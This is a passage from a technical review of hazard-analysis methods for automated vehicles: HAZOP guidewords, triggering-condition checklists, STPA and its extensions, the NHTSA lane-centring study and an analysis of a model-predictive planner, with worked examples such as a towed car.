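Analysts usually adapt the guidewords to the system. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, reproduces a set from 2016 with separate prompts for perception, planning and action. The planning prompts include "conflicting" and "physically not possible", which have no counterpart in pipework. Hawkins also describes a study for the US road safety regulator in which analysts applied seven guidewords to each of the 24 functions of a lane-centring system and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. Hawkins notes that a study at that level reveals more about component malfunctions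 than about how the vehicle behaves. There is little guidance on how to interpret guidewords for automated driving, so two teams could get quite different lists from the same system.

### CV-HAZOP

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues published *CV-HAZOP*, the first extensive HAZOP of computer vision. They wanted to know what a set of test images should contain. Their model of vision follows information from the scene to the result. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, strikes one or more objects and reaches an observer, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along the way, and the team assigned each hazard to the place where the loss first occurs.

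They divided the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the observer's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, such as transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles for the medium. The team added ten guidewords for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" and "faster / slower", to the seven standard ones.

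Combining 52 parameters with 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. At least three authors covered each location. They first worked separately, giving each combination a meaning where they could and deriving its consequences and hazards, and then compared notes. The work took a year and produced 947 distinct entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

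Some entries are obvious, such as a light source so strong that it overexposes whatever it lights, but others would be hard to think of unprompted. The guideword "spatial periodic", applied to the positions of objects, led to an entry on rows of identical objects, which an algorithm may confuse with one another. In another entry, reflections between lenses can project the outline of the aperture into the image, and software may mistake it for an object.

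Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check public datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between two camera images. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to the task and 106 impossible to verify from the images alone. They then looked for each of the remaining 289 in three datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
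|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The shares make the indoor datasets look slightly worse than they are, because the 289 hazards include outdoor conditions such as fog and snow. But about three quarters of the relevant hazards were also missing from KITTI, a standard benchmark for road scenes. Most of the hazards the experts found in the datasets involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture, or one object hiding another. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

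To test whether the hazards affected performance, the team outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the outlined area does not explain the difference.

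The KITTI results were erratic. The dataset's reference distances come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with some of the same things as the cameras, such as reflections and very dark materials. Reference values existed for 46% of pixels overall but only 37% inside the outlines. A tester who uses such a reference as an oracle therefore has less information where the system is most likely to fail.

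These experiments show that the listed hazards make stereo matching harder, but not that the list works better than unaided experts, because nobody outlined difficult regions without it for comparison. The six algorithms were also hand-designed, so the result may not carry over to a trained detector. Stereo matching fails on a blank wall for an easily explained reason, while a detector's errors depend on what was in its training data. The model behind the list has no location for training data or labels. It also assumes that the correct interpretation of the scene is given, which excludes labelling gaps.

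Later work used the checklist mainly to plan and compare datasets. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) applied a tailored version to five stereo datasets, including the artificial scenes of Sintel and Freiburg, and ran nine algorithms on them. Frames with hazards again tended to be more difficult for the algorithms, and the paper ends with a list of test cases that no dataset covered at the time. The checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023). The dissertation also describes classifiers that detect visual hazards automatically, which lets developers pick challenging frames from raw recordings.

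### Guidewords for a detector's output

CV-HAZOP applies guidewords to everything that contributes to a computer vision system's result. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) apply them to the output that perception passes to the planner. The planner has to treat this output as true, so Molloy and McDermid look for cases where it differs significantly from reality.

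They reinterpret the standard guidewords for this purpose. "No" means a missed object, and "other than" means a wrong class. "Reverse" does not apply in its original sense, because data do not flow from the computer back to the camera. They use it instead for a change of sign, such as when a pedestrian walking away from the vehicle appears to walk towards it. They drop "before" and "after" and add "intermittent", for objects that appear in some frames and vanish in others or keep changing class.

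The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why "intermittent" deserves its own entry. The test vehicle's software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road, and each time it discarded the history of her movement, so it predicted her path badly. Changes of class are common in learned perception and often harmless, but here the hand-written rule to discard the history made them dangerous. A reviewer who applied "intermittent" to the object's class and then read the tracking code could have found that rule.

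Molloy and McDermid work through scenarios and record the results in tables. For a lane-centring system, they apply the guideword "as well as" to the drivable area, meaning that the system also treats something else as road. This could be the hard shoulder on a motorway, or a cycle lane or the pavement in a town. Each table row is meant to lead to safety requirements. Applying "reverse" to the distance of the vehicle ahead gives a negative number, which is physically impossible for a forward-facing sensor, so the system should detect and reject it.

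The column of causes is much less informative. It includes "incorrect interpretation of camera data" for every deviation in the lane-centring tables. That cause applies to any network that mistakes a cycle lane for road, but a tester can't use it to work out which cycle lanes to photograph.

They anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, and answer that such errors keep appearing in vehicles already on sale. For instance, a Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light. The answer is fair, but it doesn't show that a HAZOP would have caught these errors. Their tables illustrate the method on generic functions, and at the time of writing they had only begun to try it on a small delivery robot.

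### Noise factors

Noise-factor analysis lists the ways a camera's image can deteriorate and sorts them by origin. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing list of thirty factors in five groups: differences between individual cameras, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems. The last group includes distortion by a curved windscreen.

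They keep the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and give each a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be absent, low (tolerable for the AI) or high (bad enough to impair detection). They then list the possible combinations within each group, producing grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Each row becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement, such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away.

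This approach is useful because a missing requirement shows up as an empty row, but the number of rows is a weakness. The five grids have 252 rows in total, and combining situations across the groups would give about 80.6 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical combinations to future work. Their position paper uses illustrative expert input, and some details are unclear. For example, it lists lens scratches as occurring together with obstructions, yet one of the printed rows has a scratch and no obstruction.

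They also leave out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these don't change the content of an image. But a tracker needs a series of images, and dropped frames could produce the deviations that Molloy and McDermid call "late" and "intermittent". Like the sensor analyses in the previous section, the grids cover poor images but not unfamiliar objects in good ones.

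### Checklists of scenario factors

With a guideword, the analyst starts from a deviation and looks for the circumstances in which it could occur, whereas with a checklist of scenario factors, the analyst starts from the circumstances and works out how they might affect the system. ISO 21448 includes such factors in an annex, and a common scheme sorts them into six layers: roads and signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information.

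In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built a database of potential triggering conditions from the ISO annex and a British standard. The database runs from broad categories to specific entries, for example from environmental conditions through weather and snow to heavy snow. They used it to analyse emergency braking on a mobile robot built as a test rig. The robot has a LiDAR at each corner, and its software combines their data into a grid of occupied space and brakes when an object comes too close.

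To trace the effect of a condition, they divide the function into sensing, perception algorithm, decision and actuation. They start with a simple scenario in which the robot drives towards a stationary object on a dry road in clear weather. They then add one condition at a time and ask experts and developers which part it would affect. Heavy snow may shorten the range of the LiDAR so that the robot detects the object too late. In dense fog, the sensors may detect the fog as an object, causing the robot to brake unnecessarily.

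Expósito Jiménez and colleagues' rain example reveals a gap in hand-written logic. The robot computes its minimum distance with a formula that assumes it can brake at 5 m/s². At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second and the acceleration they allow for in that second, the formula gives 40 m. If a wet road reduced the braking to 3 m/s², the same formula would give 57 m, and a robot that still waited until 40 m would hit the object. They classify this as reduced efficiency of actuation, but they propose detecting rain and changing the numbers in the formula. If the operational design domain included rain, the lack of this adjustment would be an omitted requirement. Someone using a plain checklist can therefore find such gaps if they trace the condition all the way to the formula.

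Testers also have to turn the words into numbers. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) represents heavy snow as visibility of at most 500 m, and a fuller version adds lower road friction and a range of light levels. For heavy snow at night, the tool applies the stricter of the two conditions' light limits. It then compares the system's performance with and without a potential triggering condition to decide whether it is a real one. The paper explicitly excludes insufficiencies of specification. The numbers also leave out much that matters to a learned detector, such as how snow piled on a parked car changes its outline.

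### Zhu's conditions and workshops

A list of single factors easily misses conditions that depend on how things behave or are connected. Zhu began to systematise triggering conditions with colleagues at Volkswagen in 2022 and completed the work in a dissertation, *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025). Zhu distinguishes three types of external condition: the presence or absence of something, such as debris on the road; a behaviour, such as a tractor losing hay; and an interaction, such as a school bus blocking the road. Each type has a fixed format with a limited vocabulary, so a computer can sort the conditions and match them to test scenarios.

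Every entry also lists the part of the system the condition is likely to affect. Zhu recommends recording only the first weakness in the chain from sensing to action. If the vehicle brakes hard for a plastic bag, the entry should read "sense", because a system that recognised the bag would probably not have braked. This keeps the catalogue simple, but it could leave a weakness in the planner unrecorded. For example, a rule to brake hard for anything unidentified may be worth changing even if perception improves.

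Zhu finds triggering conditions by applying guidewords to manoeuvres. The analyst breaks a scenario down into intended manoeuvres and looks up the possible deviations in a table. For a lane change, "too much" means overshooting the target lane, "too little" means not reaching it, and "falsified" means performing a different manoeuvre. The analyst keeps the hazardous deviations and, for each one, fills in a matrix of scene elements against parts of the driving system. In one example, the vehicle passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the road, and the hazardous deviation is an unintended stop. The analysis identified several possible causes, including clothing that blends into the background, a cyclist so close to a roadside barrier that the software can't separate the two, and hand gestures that the planner misreads as an intention to ride back into the lane.

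Zhu tried the method in four workshops with 16 developers and test engineers, using scenes from a drive through Hamburg. They produced 122 conditions. (The counts for the individual sessions add up to 162, presumably because some conditions came up more than once.)

In the fourth workshop, the experts first analysed one scenario with the full method, for which Zhu had planned 100 minutes, and found 20 conditions. In a later session, planned for 20 minutes, they used only the matrix, without a scenario, and found 43. The comparison is rough because the longer session overran, and the experts were still learning the method during it but had more practice by the shorter one. The counts also don't show whether the conditions are real or new. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the full method finds more conditions per hour, and some participants complained of its overhead. One praised it for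 bringing out conditions that involve behaviour, which is arguably where simple checklists are weakest.

In *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*, Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025) derive test scenarios from triggering conditions and run them in simulation on a virtual driving system. They report that the results helped them locate the system's weaknesses. They also applied the method to several conditions and ordinary scenarios from industry. This work makes it plausible that the conditions are useful, but simulation of this kind can't show how many of the workshop conditions would cause problems for a real vehicle.

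### What guidewords can reach

Guidewords work well for finding missing requirements. For each deviation, the team can check whether any requirement covers it and record a gap if none does, even before the system is built. If the logic is hand-written, the team can also read the code to see what it would do.

Guidewords should also be able to expose labelling gaps if a team applies them to the annotation rules. For the instruction "draw one box around each vehicle", "part of" leads the team to consider a car half hidden by a wall, and "other than" leads them to consider a photograph of a car on the side of a van. The instruction doesn't make clear how to label either one. Neither Zendel and colleagues nor Molloy and McDermid used guidewords this way, so it is uncertain how many gaps this would expose in practice.

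For training-data gaps, the method mostly produces unconfirmed possibilities. A network could in principle make every error in the detector table, and the table doesn't show which errors are more likely. Combining each error with different object classes, weather and road types soon produces more cases than anyone can test.

Defenders of the method can reply that this breadth is its purpose. Zendel and colleagues want a guideword to "trigger the imagination", and Menon and Rainer (2025), who adapt HAZOP to other fields, likewise emphasize the discussion that guidewords prompt rather than working through them by rote. A team that wrote down only errors it had already seen would never find an unknown one. This argument seems right for requirements and labels, where the main difficulty is thinking of the case. For a trained network it is only a partial answer, because the team knows what kinds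 of error to measure but still has to find the images that cause them.

Guidewords are also limited, for code and networks alike, to parameters that someone has named. For example, the distance formula that misplaces the car on the flat trailer has no term for the height of the object's lowest point above the road. An analyst who applied "more" to that height would find the trailered car, but one who took the parameters from the code would never consider the height.

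### "Reverse" and the towed car

The detector table has the same problem with the car towed backwards, since orientation is not among its five parameters. Applying "reverse" to motion gives a receding car that seems to approach, which may not make the analyst think of a tow truck. If the analyst adds orientation, the towed car is hard to overlook, because a car faces opposite to its direction of travel when it is backing up, has spun on ice, or is being towed by its rear wheels. In Zhu's format, the towing case is an interaction in which a recovery truck tows a car rear end first ahead of the automated vehicle.

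The team can use that line to check whether the requirements and the annotation rules cover vehicles under tow, and to question the planner's rule that a car moves in the direction it faces. The team still has to test the network on pictures of towed cars to learn what it outputs on a clear day.

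## STPA: tracing unsafe commands back to their causes

A guideword analysis depends on which parameters the team has listed, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes its list from a model of the system. The team diagrams which components command which others, identifies when each command would be dangerous, and works out why a component might give it in those conditions.

A component often issues an unsafe command because it is acting on false information. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that lands with its thruster running. When its legs unfold, their vibration produces a false touchdown signal, so the computer switches off the thruster in mid-air and the craft crashes. No part has to break for this to happen. In ISO 21448 terms, the vibration is close to a triggering condition, and the weakness is that the computer treats one signal as proof of landing.

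### "Brake" in four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. An automated vehicle's "brake" command illustrates what each step contributes.

The team begins by naming losses and hazards. A loss can involve anything people value, including money or reputation, but here it means death or injury. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. The two hazards that matter for braking are coming too close to a pedestrian and slowing sharply in traffic for no reason.

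The team then models the control structure. In a simple version, the planner commands braking, a motion controller turns the command into brake pressure, and the brakes slow the vehicle. Sensors and the perception network send information back to the planner. Every controller has a control algorithm, the rules it uses to choose a command, and a process model, its representation of whatever it controls. The STPA term for the contents of the process model is "beliefs". A planner's beliefs are stored data, such as a list of objects with their positions, speeds and predicted paths.

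The team then identifies unsafe control actions by asking when it would be dangerous for the planner to withhold the command, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time.

| "Brake" is | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is standing in the lane |
| Given wrongly | The lane is clear and a motorcyclist is close behind |
| Given too late | The vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian is only 12 m away |
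| Stopped too soon | The pedestrian is still in the lane but has left the camera's view |
| Applied too long | The pedestrian has gone and the vehicle halts in fast traffic |

At 50 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop. If it starts braking 12 m from the pedestrian, it hits them at about 25 km/h.

In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the first row, for example, the planner may have the pedestrian in its model of the scene but follow a bad rule, such as braking only for people on a marked crossing. It may give the command to brake, but another function may override it. Or it may not brake because its model shows the lane as clear.

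That belief can have several causes. The network may have missed the pedestrian. It may have detected the pedestrian, but a fusion rule discarded the detection because the radar did not confirm it. Or the tracking software may have predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the lane by the time the vehicle arrived. If the fusion and prediction rules are hand-written, an engineer can read them to see whether the last two scenarios are possible, but there is no such rule to read for a detection the network missed.

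### From a false belief to a scene

"The planner represents the lane as clear" is a useful result, but it describes the vehicle's internal state. A triggering condition is part of the scenario, so the analyst still has to identify which scenes would produce that state.

The fusion rule would produce the unsafe command if a lorry's strong radar echo hid the pedestrian's, and the prediction rule would produce it if the pedestrian stopped halfway across. The analyst can construct both scenes from the rules. For the network, the analyst can suggest low sun or a squatting pedestrian, as the sensor analyses did, but has to run the network to find out whether either matters.

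The belief also helps testers design that test. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* gives an example with a human safety driver in a prototype Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within set conditions. The unsafe action is braking too late for a roundabout while the automated system is off. The driver may believe the system is on because the display updates late and still shows it as on. The testers therefore deliberately delay the display as the vehicle approaches the roundabout. To pass, the driver must neither form the false belief nor rely on the display in the way that led to it.

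The same reasoning could apply to a planner. A tester would put a squatting pedestrian in the lane and check the planner's object list as well as the vehicle's movement, because a vehicle can stop for the wrong reason. If it brakes for a shadow beside the pedestrian, a tester who looks only at its movement will record a pass.

### A fifth step for triggering conditions

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, make the search for scenes an explicit fifth step because they consider the handbook's instructions for loss scenarios too vague to reliably produce a list of triggering conditions. For each scenario, the analyst records a functional insufficiency that links it to a condition in the surroundings. For example, a vehicle reacts too late to a person because perception gave the planner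 wrong information. The condition is a low sun, and the insufficiency is that the sensors are not robust enough against glare.

They tried the method on a Level 4 vehicle, with support from colleagues at Volkswagen, and limited it to one hazard: the vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian. They described two ways this could happen, which were failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane and steering out of the lane towards one nearby. The analysis then went as follows:

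| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 14 |
| Left after setting aside errors by remote human operators | 12 |
| Loss scenarios | 103 |
| Loss scenarios relevant to SOTIF | 55 |
| Triggering conditions | 18 |

Most of the 48 discarded scenarios involved failures of control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. In one of the 103 scenarios, the vehicle meets a pedestrian in its lane, and the motion controller gives no brake command because the vehicle's estimate of its own movement is poor. An analyst who thought only about detecting pedestrians would probably miss this cause.

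Graubohm and colleagues chose the 18 conditions to cover the main types and merged many of the weather conditions in ISO 21448 into a few, such as rain and a wet road, so the total doesn't show how many conditions the analysis found. The links between conditions and scenarios are more informative. Some conditions are linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios to as many as 14 possible conditions. A developer who fixes a problem with low sun in one component can use these links to find other places where low sun might cause trouble.

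The study did not test whether any of the 18 conditions would make a real vehicle misbehave, or compare the method with another. Graubohm and colleagues leave open how to check that an STPA is thorough and whether it can be applied to a larger system, when one hazard already produced 103 scenarios. They also found their scenarios too abstract to suggest much about the scene beyond the pedestrian, and propose linking them to a model of the operational design domain. However, the added detail would slow a manual analysis.

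### Disputes over the method

Graubohm and colleagues have two main objections to the worked example of STPA in the annex to ISO 21448. The example goes from unsafe control actions straight to "causal factors" without writing out loss scenarios, which they think could restrict the search to weaknesses the team already knows. It also doesn't separate the causal factors into triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies and faulty component outputs. This matters in practice because a tester can recreate low sun but can't recreate "misclassification" without knowing what causes it.

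They also reject the example's use of "hazardous behaviour" for unsafe control actions. They define hazardous behaviour as a movement of the whole vehicle that someone outside could see, and an unsafe control action as an error in what one component sends to another. The distinction seems worth keeping because a planner may wrongly command braking, but the vehicle won't brake if the motion controller rejects the command.

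Zhu and colleagues went further in 2022, arguing that STPA gives too little guidance on drawing the control structure and deriving causes, so the analysis turns into haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues accept that guidance is lacking but reply that the search is still directed, since every cause must explain a particular unsafe command. They see STPA as a way to check and extend a list that experts have already made. This defence is reasonable for the first four steps but weaker for the fifth, where the analyst still has to think of triggering conditions such as low sun.

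In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) addresses the same weakness by proposing a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. A fixed structure should make it easier to notice that nobody has considered, say, a command that arrives but has no effect, though it won't reveal that a type of scene is missing.

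Another weakness is that STPA takes hazards as an input and contributes little to finding them, as Graubohm and colleagues stress. If the team overlooks a hazardous behaviour, such as rolling backwards into a pedestrian on a hill, it won't look for the commands that cause it, and every later step will be incomplete.

### The highway chauffeur study

The most detailed public example comes from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analyse a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives on motorways without constant supervision but needs a driver ready to take over when asked. The study covers only keeping to a lane and changing lanes at constant speed. It follows the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and includes no simulation or road tests.

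Becker and colleagues defined three commands that the system can issue: adjust the position in the lane, change lanes, and ask the driver to take over. They combined each command with the states of a few context variables. For a lane change, the target lane has four possible states (clear, or a vehicle beside, ahead or behind) and the current lane has two (clear, or something ahead), which makes eight contexts. The other two commands have eight and nine, for a total of 25. The study applies six guidewords to each context instead of the handbook's four groups, so the team had 150 combinations to assess before it turned to the driver's commands. An algorithm from logic design then merged the unsafe combinations that differ only in irrelevant details.

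This enumeration is complete only for the variables chosen. The lane-change table includes whether a vehicle is behind but not how fast it is approaching. A rule that requires only a 40 m gap has the same omission. Speed appears later in the study, in the analysis of whether the software updates its map often enough to capture fast vehicles.

Becker and colleagues report four hazards, 81 triggering events (the older term for triggering conditions) and 126 possible countermeasures. The 81 divide as follows:

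| Source of the problem | Triggering events |
|---|---|
| Camera, radar, GPS and maps | 20 |
| Perception software | 30 |
| Planning software | 5 |
| System as a whole | 4 |
| Driver interface and driver misuse | 22 |

The analysts had no actual control algorithms or cost functions to examine, and they combined most of the planner into a single block, so the small number of planning entries doesn't mean that planning is safer. Three of the five entries concern misreading whether the driver wants to take over. Another is a planned path that becomes impossible halfway through a lane change, for instance because a vehicle in the target lane brakes suddenly.

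Even without code, the study found several gaps in logic. Where lane markings are missing, the system may follow the vehicle ahead. While reviewing variables from a national database of fatal crashes, the analysts noticed that the driver ahead might be swerving or leaving the road. The rule therefore needs a further requirement, and they suggest comparing that vehicle's path with landmarks. They also found that the system might hand control back to the driver and the brakes might then respond to a request from another system. Each component could meet its own requirements when this happens, because the missing requirement concerns how the components work together.

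The perception entries are less useful for testing. Five of the seven for the lane-detection software name an error, such as placing a lane line outside the current lane, but describe no scene. The other two mention exit ramps and branching lanes, and marks that look like lane lines, such as skid marks. Becker and colleagues recognise that some entries are too general and show how to refine them. For example, "Low contrast between lane markings and road" can become markings just after the surface changes from asphalt to concrete, or short markings at roadworks. They provide 210 scenario variables to help with this and match them to the triggering events.

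STPA's contribution is also hard to determine. According to the report, the analysts first listed known limits of sensors and algorithms and then used STPA to find additional causes, but the tables don't separate the two. *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, an earlier account of the project by Rau, Becker and Brewer, attributes the entries for sensors and algorithms to an analysis of their limits and mentions STPA only for driver misuse. The 50 entries for sensors and perception are therefore weak evidence that STPA can find perception problems.

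Graubohm and colleagues also dispute the use of STPA to identify hazards here, because they think a team must know the hazards before it starts. Becker and colleagues started from types of crash and derived their four hazards while examining the commands, so STPA can evidently help add hazards to a list. But it could only add hazards connected with the three system commands and the driver actions they chose to study.

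### What the study says about machine learning

Becker and colleagues include the limits of machine learning and neural networks in their definition of a triggering event, and name the quality and completeness of training data as a limit on algorithms. They also warn that safety engineers may not fully understand how a system reaches a decision. For example, a test with misleading road markings should distinguish a system that detected the correct lane from one that followed it by chance.

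None of the 59 triggering events outside the driver categories mentions training data or labels. The lane-detection entries refer to edge detection and a standard technique for finding straight lines, both hand-designed. Most of the countermeasures for this software require a minimum detection rate or set limits on lighting, contrast and marking width, without specifying values. Such requirements can expose a poor network, but they don't help identify which examples are missing from its training data.

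The cause is partly how STPA draws systems. In an ordinary control structure, the network is a box that sends information to the planner. An analyst can describe what happens if the information is missing, wrong or late, but the box contains no rule that could explain the error. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply STPA to cameras, radar and LiDAR in *Research on Typical SOTIF Trigger Conditions of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Layer*, but dividing perception into its sensors mainly helps with conditions that degrade a signal and does not remove this difficulty.

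Graubohm and colleagues made a related simplification for control units. They dropped STPA's distinction between a flaw in a controller's algorithm and a flaw in its process model because they found that the possible causes were the same. That may be sensible early in development, before any code exists. Later, dropping the distinction would hide the difference between a planner whose process model wrongly shows a clear lane and one whose model includes the pedestrian but whose algorithm has a bad rule. An engineer would fix the bad rule by rewriting it, but correcting the process model might require new training data.

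### Modelling how the network was made

STPA can include the people who built the network, rather than treating the network as a black box. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does this with an extension called DeepSTPA. It adds control loops for the machine-learning lifecycle, so that the analysis also covers the development process that produced the network. A team that writes labelling rules can then count as a controller. Its instructions are the commands, which annotators carry out, and the dataset is what it controls. Checks on the finished labels provide the feedback.

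The usual questions about unsafe commands then apply to development decisions. In a hypothetical project to detect pedestrians, they might lead to these scenarios:

| Who decides | Unsafe decision | False belief behind it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Gives no requirement for people lying in the road | Everyone on foot is upright | Omitted requirement |
| Author of labelling rules | Gives no instruction for a person pushing a bicycle | All annotators will choose the same class | Labelling gap |
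| Data manager | Ends data collection too soon | 100,000 images must include enough pedestrians at night | Training-data gap |

The analysis now covers all three types of specification gap. STPA also involves examining the feedback that allowed the false belief to persist. The data manager saw only the total number of images, so the project needs a separate count of pedestrians at night. Whoever wrote the labelling rules never saw how often annotators disagreed, so the project needs to measure disagreement for each type of case.

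The extra loops still don't show which unusual pedestrians the network will miss. Someone has to think of a case, such as a person lying in the road, or find it in the data. But analysts can use the loops to find a bad procedure without knowing the rare case in advance. For example, they may find that nobody receives reports of disagreements between annotators, which is a weakness whatever the annotators disagree about.

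DeepSTPA also models functions inside the network, layer by layer, to find root causes. This seems harder to put into practice, because although an analyst can say what a fusion rule should do, training does not normally assign a layer a task such as "find the pedestrian's legs". It is therefore unclear when that layer's output would count as unsafe.

### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA involves working through combinations and filling in tables, so language models are an obvious aid. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT for an STPA of an automatic emergency braking system and of a system that manages electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but concluded that carefully designed collaboration between humans and ChatGPT could do better than human experts. Following common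 guidelines for writing prompts made no statistically significant difference.

The finding about unaided use is probably out of date, because language models have improved greatly since 2023. The benefit of dividing the work well between model and engineer may last longer. A model can go through 150 combinations without fatigue, and an engineer who knows the vehicle can then reject those that its architecture rules out.

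Error rates for such work depend on the list used for scoring. Suppose experts list 20 unsafe commands and a language model finds 18 of them. Its omission rate is 10%, but that doesn't count any command that both the model and the experts overlooked. If the model proposes a valid command that the experts missed, a scorer who relies on the list will record an error. This matters especially for triggering conditions, because the most valuable ones are those the experts haven't thought of. In a fair evaluation, people would judge each proposal that isn't on the list and test at least some of them on the system.

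### The towed car as an unsafe command

For the car towed backwards, the unsafe action is full braking while the gap to the vehicle ahead is constant and a motorcyclist is close behind. The planner commands it because it treats the towed car as one approaching head-on.

Tracing this belief through the control structure leads the analyst to the planner's heading rule, which nothing checks against the radar. The analyst can now add the missing constraint that the planner must not treat a vehicle as oncoming based on its heading alone when reliable measurements show that the gap is not closing. The analyst can write this constraint without thinking of a tow truck, and it would also help with a van that has a picture of a car's front on its rear doors.

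To find the towed car, an analyst must also ask which scenes make a vehicle's heading differ from its direction of travel. The list in the NHTSA study would help. It includes towed vehicles and car transporters as direct triggers of an error in which tracking software detects only part of a vehicle, such as a lorry's cab without its trailer. This error is different from a reversed heading, but an analyst who read the entry could easily go on to ask which way the towed vehicle faces.

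For the car on the flat trailer, the unsafe action is braking too late, because the planner uses a distance of 40 m for a car that is 20 m away. The analyst can trace this error to the assumption that the car's tyres touch the road if the control structure shows how the software calculates distance. If it shows only a box called "perception", the analyst may stop there and blame the network for an error in a hand-written formula.

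## Analysing and searching the planner

An engineer can read the rules, thresholds and constraints of a hand-written planner and ask what situation on the road would make each one false. For example, a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one doesn't cover a light that has lost power, so a power cut is a potential triggering condition. STPA instead starts from an unsafe command and works back to the assumption behind it.

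### A planner based on model predictive control

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a planner for German motorways that uses model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem as the vehicle moves. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner computes a path and speed for the next six seconds. It minimises an objective function that decreases with progress and increases when the vehicle leaves the lane centre, comes near obstacles, or steers or brakes harshly. The solution must also satisfy constraints. In an emergency, the planner may relax those on comfort and traffic rules, but never those that prevent collisions or keep the tyres within their grip.

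They applied seven of the analysis methods that ISO 21448 suggests. These covered the operational design domain, the system architecture, links to other modules, the algorithm and its outputs, extreme parameter values, conditions known from similar systems, and the road environment. Most of this amounts to reading the design systematically. It produced 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, including these:

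| Assumption in the design | Condition that breaks it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Six seconds is far enough to look ahead | A stationary queue just beyond that horizon | Cap the speed according to available braking |
| Other vehicles only drive forwards | A car ahead reverses in a traffic jam | Stop automatically at low speed |
| The vehicle always keeps to a lane | Traffic parts to let an ambulance through | Add a driving mode for this case |
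| Drivers behind keep their distance | A tailgater is close when the vehicle brakes suddenly | Penalise hard braking and take the gap behind into account |
| A simple tyre model is accurate | The road suddenly becomes wet, icy or oily | Switch to a better tyre model and exclude temperatures below 4 °C |
| The gap ahead never falls below the minimum | A faster car cuts in close ahead | Relax the minimum if that car is pulling away |

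The speed cap is the braking deceleration multiplied by six seconds. At 6 m/s² this gives 36 m/s, or about 130 km/h, which was the original top speed. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the cap drops to about 86 km/h. Another change keeps the first 0.2 seconds of each plan fixed, so that the planner and the steering controller don't cause oscillations by correcting each other. The speed cap formula doesn't subtract this time. Doing so would lower the cap by about 4 km/h at 6 m/s². The difference is small, but it shows that fixing one insufficiency can disturb an assumption elsewhere.

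The redesign also adds a backup planner, which runs constantly on a separate computer with a different solver and ignores comfort and traffic rules. A new module switches to it when the main planner has found no safe path. Seven special driving modes cover situations such as wrong-way drivers and oversized loads. The operational design domain now requires a game fence, because a wild boar on the road could leave the planner without a solution.

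Most of the conditions in the table expose requirements that the design visibly omits, so the case for them is strong. However, Conrad and Schildbach leave the simulation study to future work, so the conditions remain potential ones and the redesign is untested. Some of the fixes also depend on another module. For instance, the mode for letting an ambulance through works only if something else recognises the situation. Conrad and Schildbach also leave merging lanes with unclear right of way to further research.

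Even though the planner's constraints are readable, it is hard to predict from them how a solver will behave on a particular problem. One of the 14 insufficiencies is that the solver may fail for numerical reasons although a safe path exists, and the paper identifies no specific condition that triggers this failure.

### Searching for a violation

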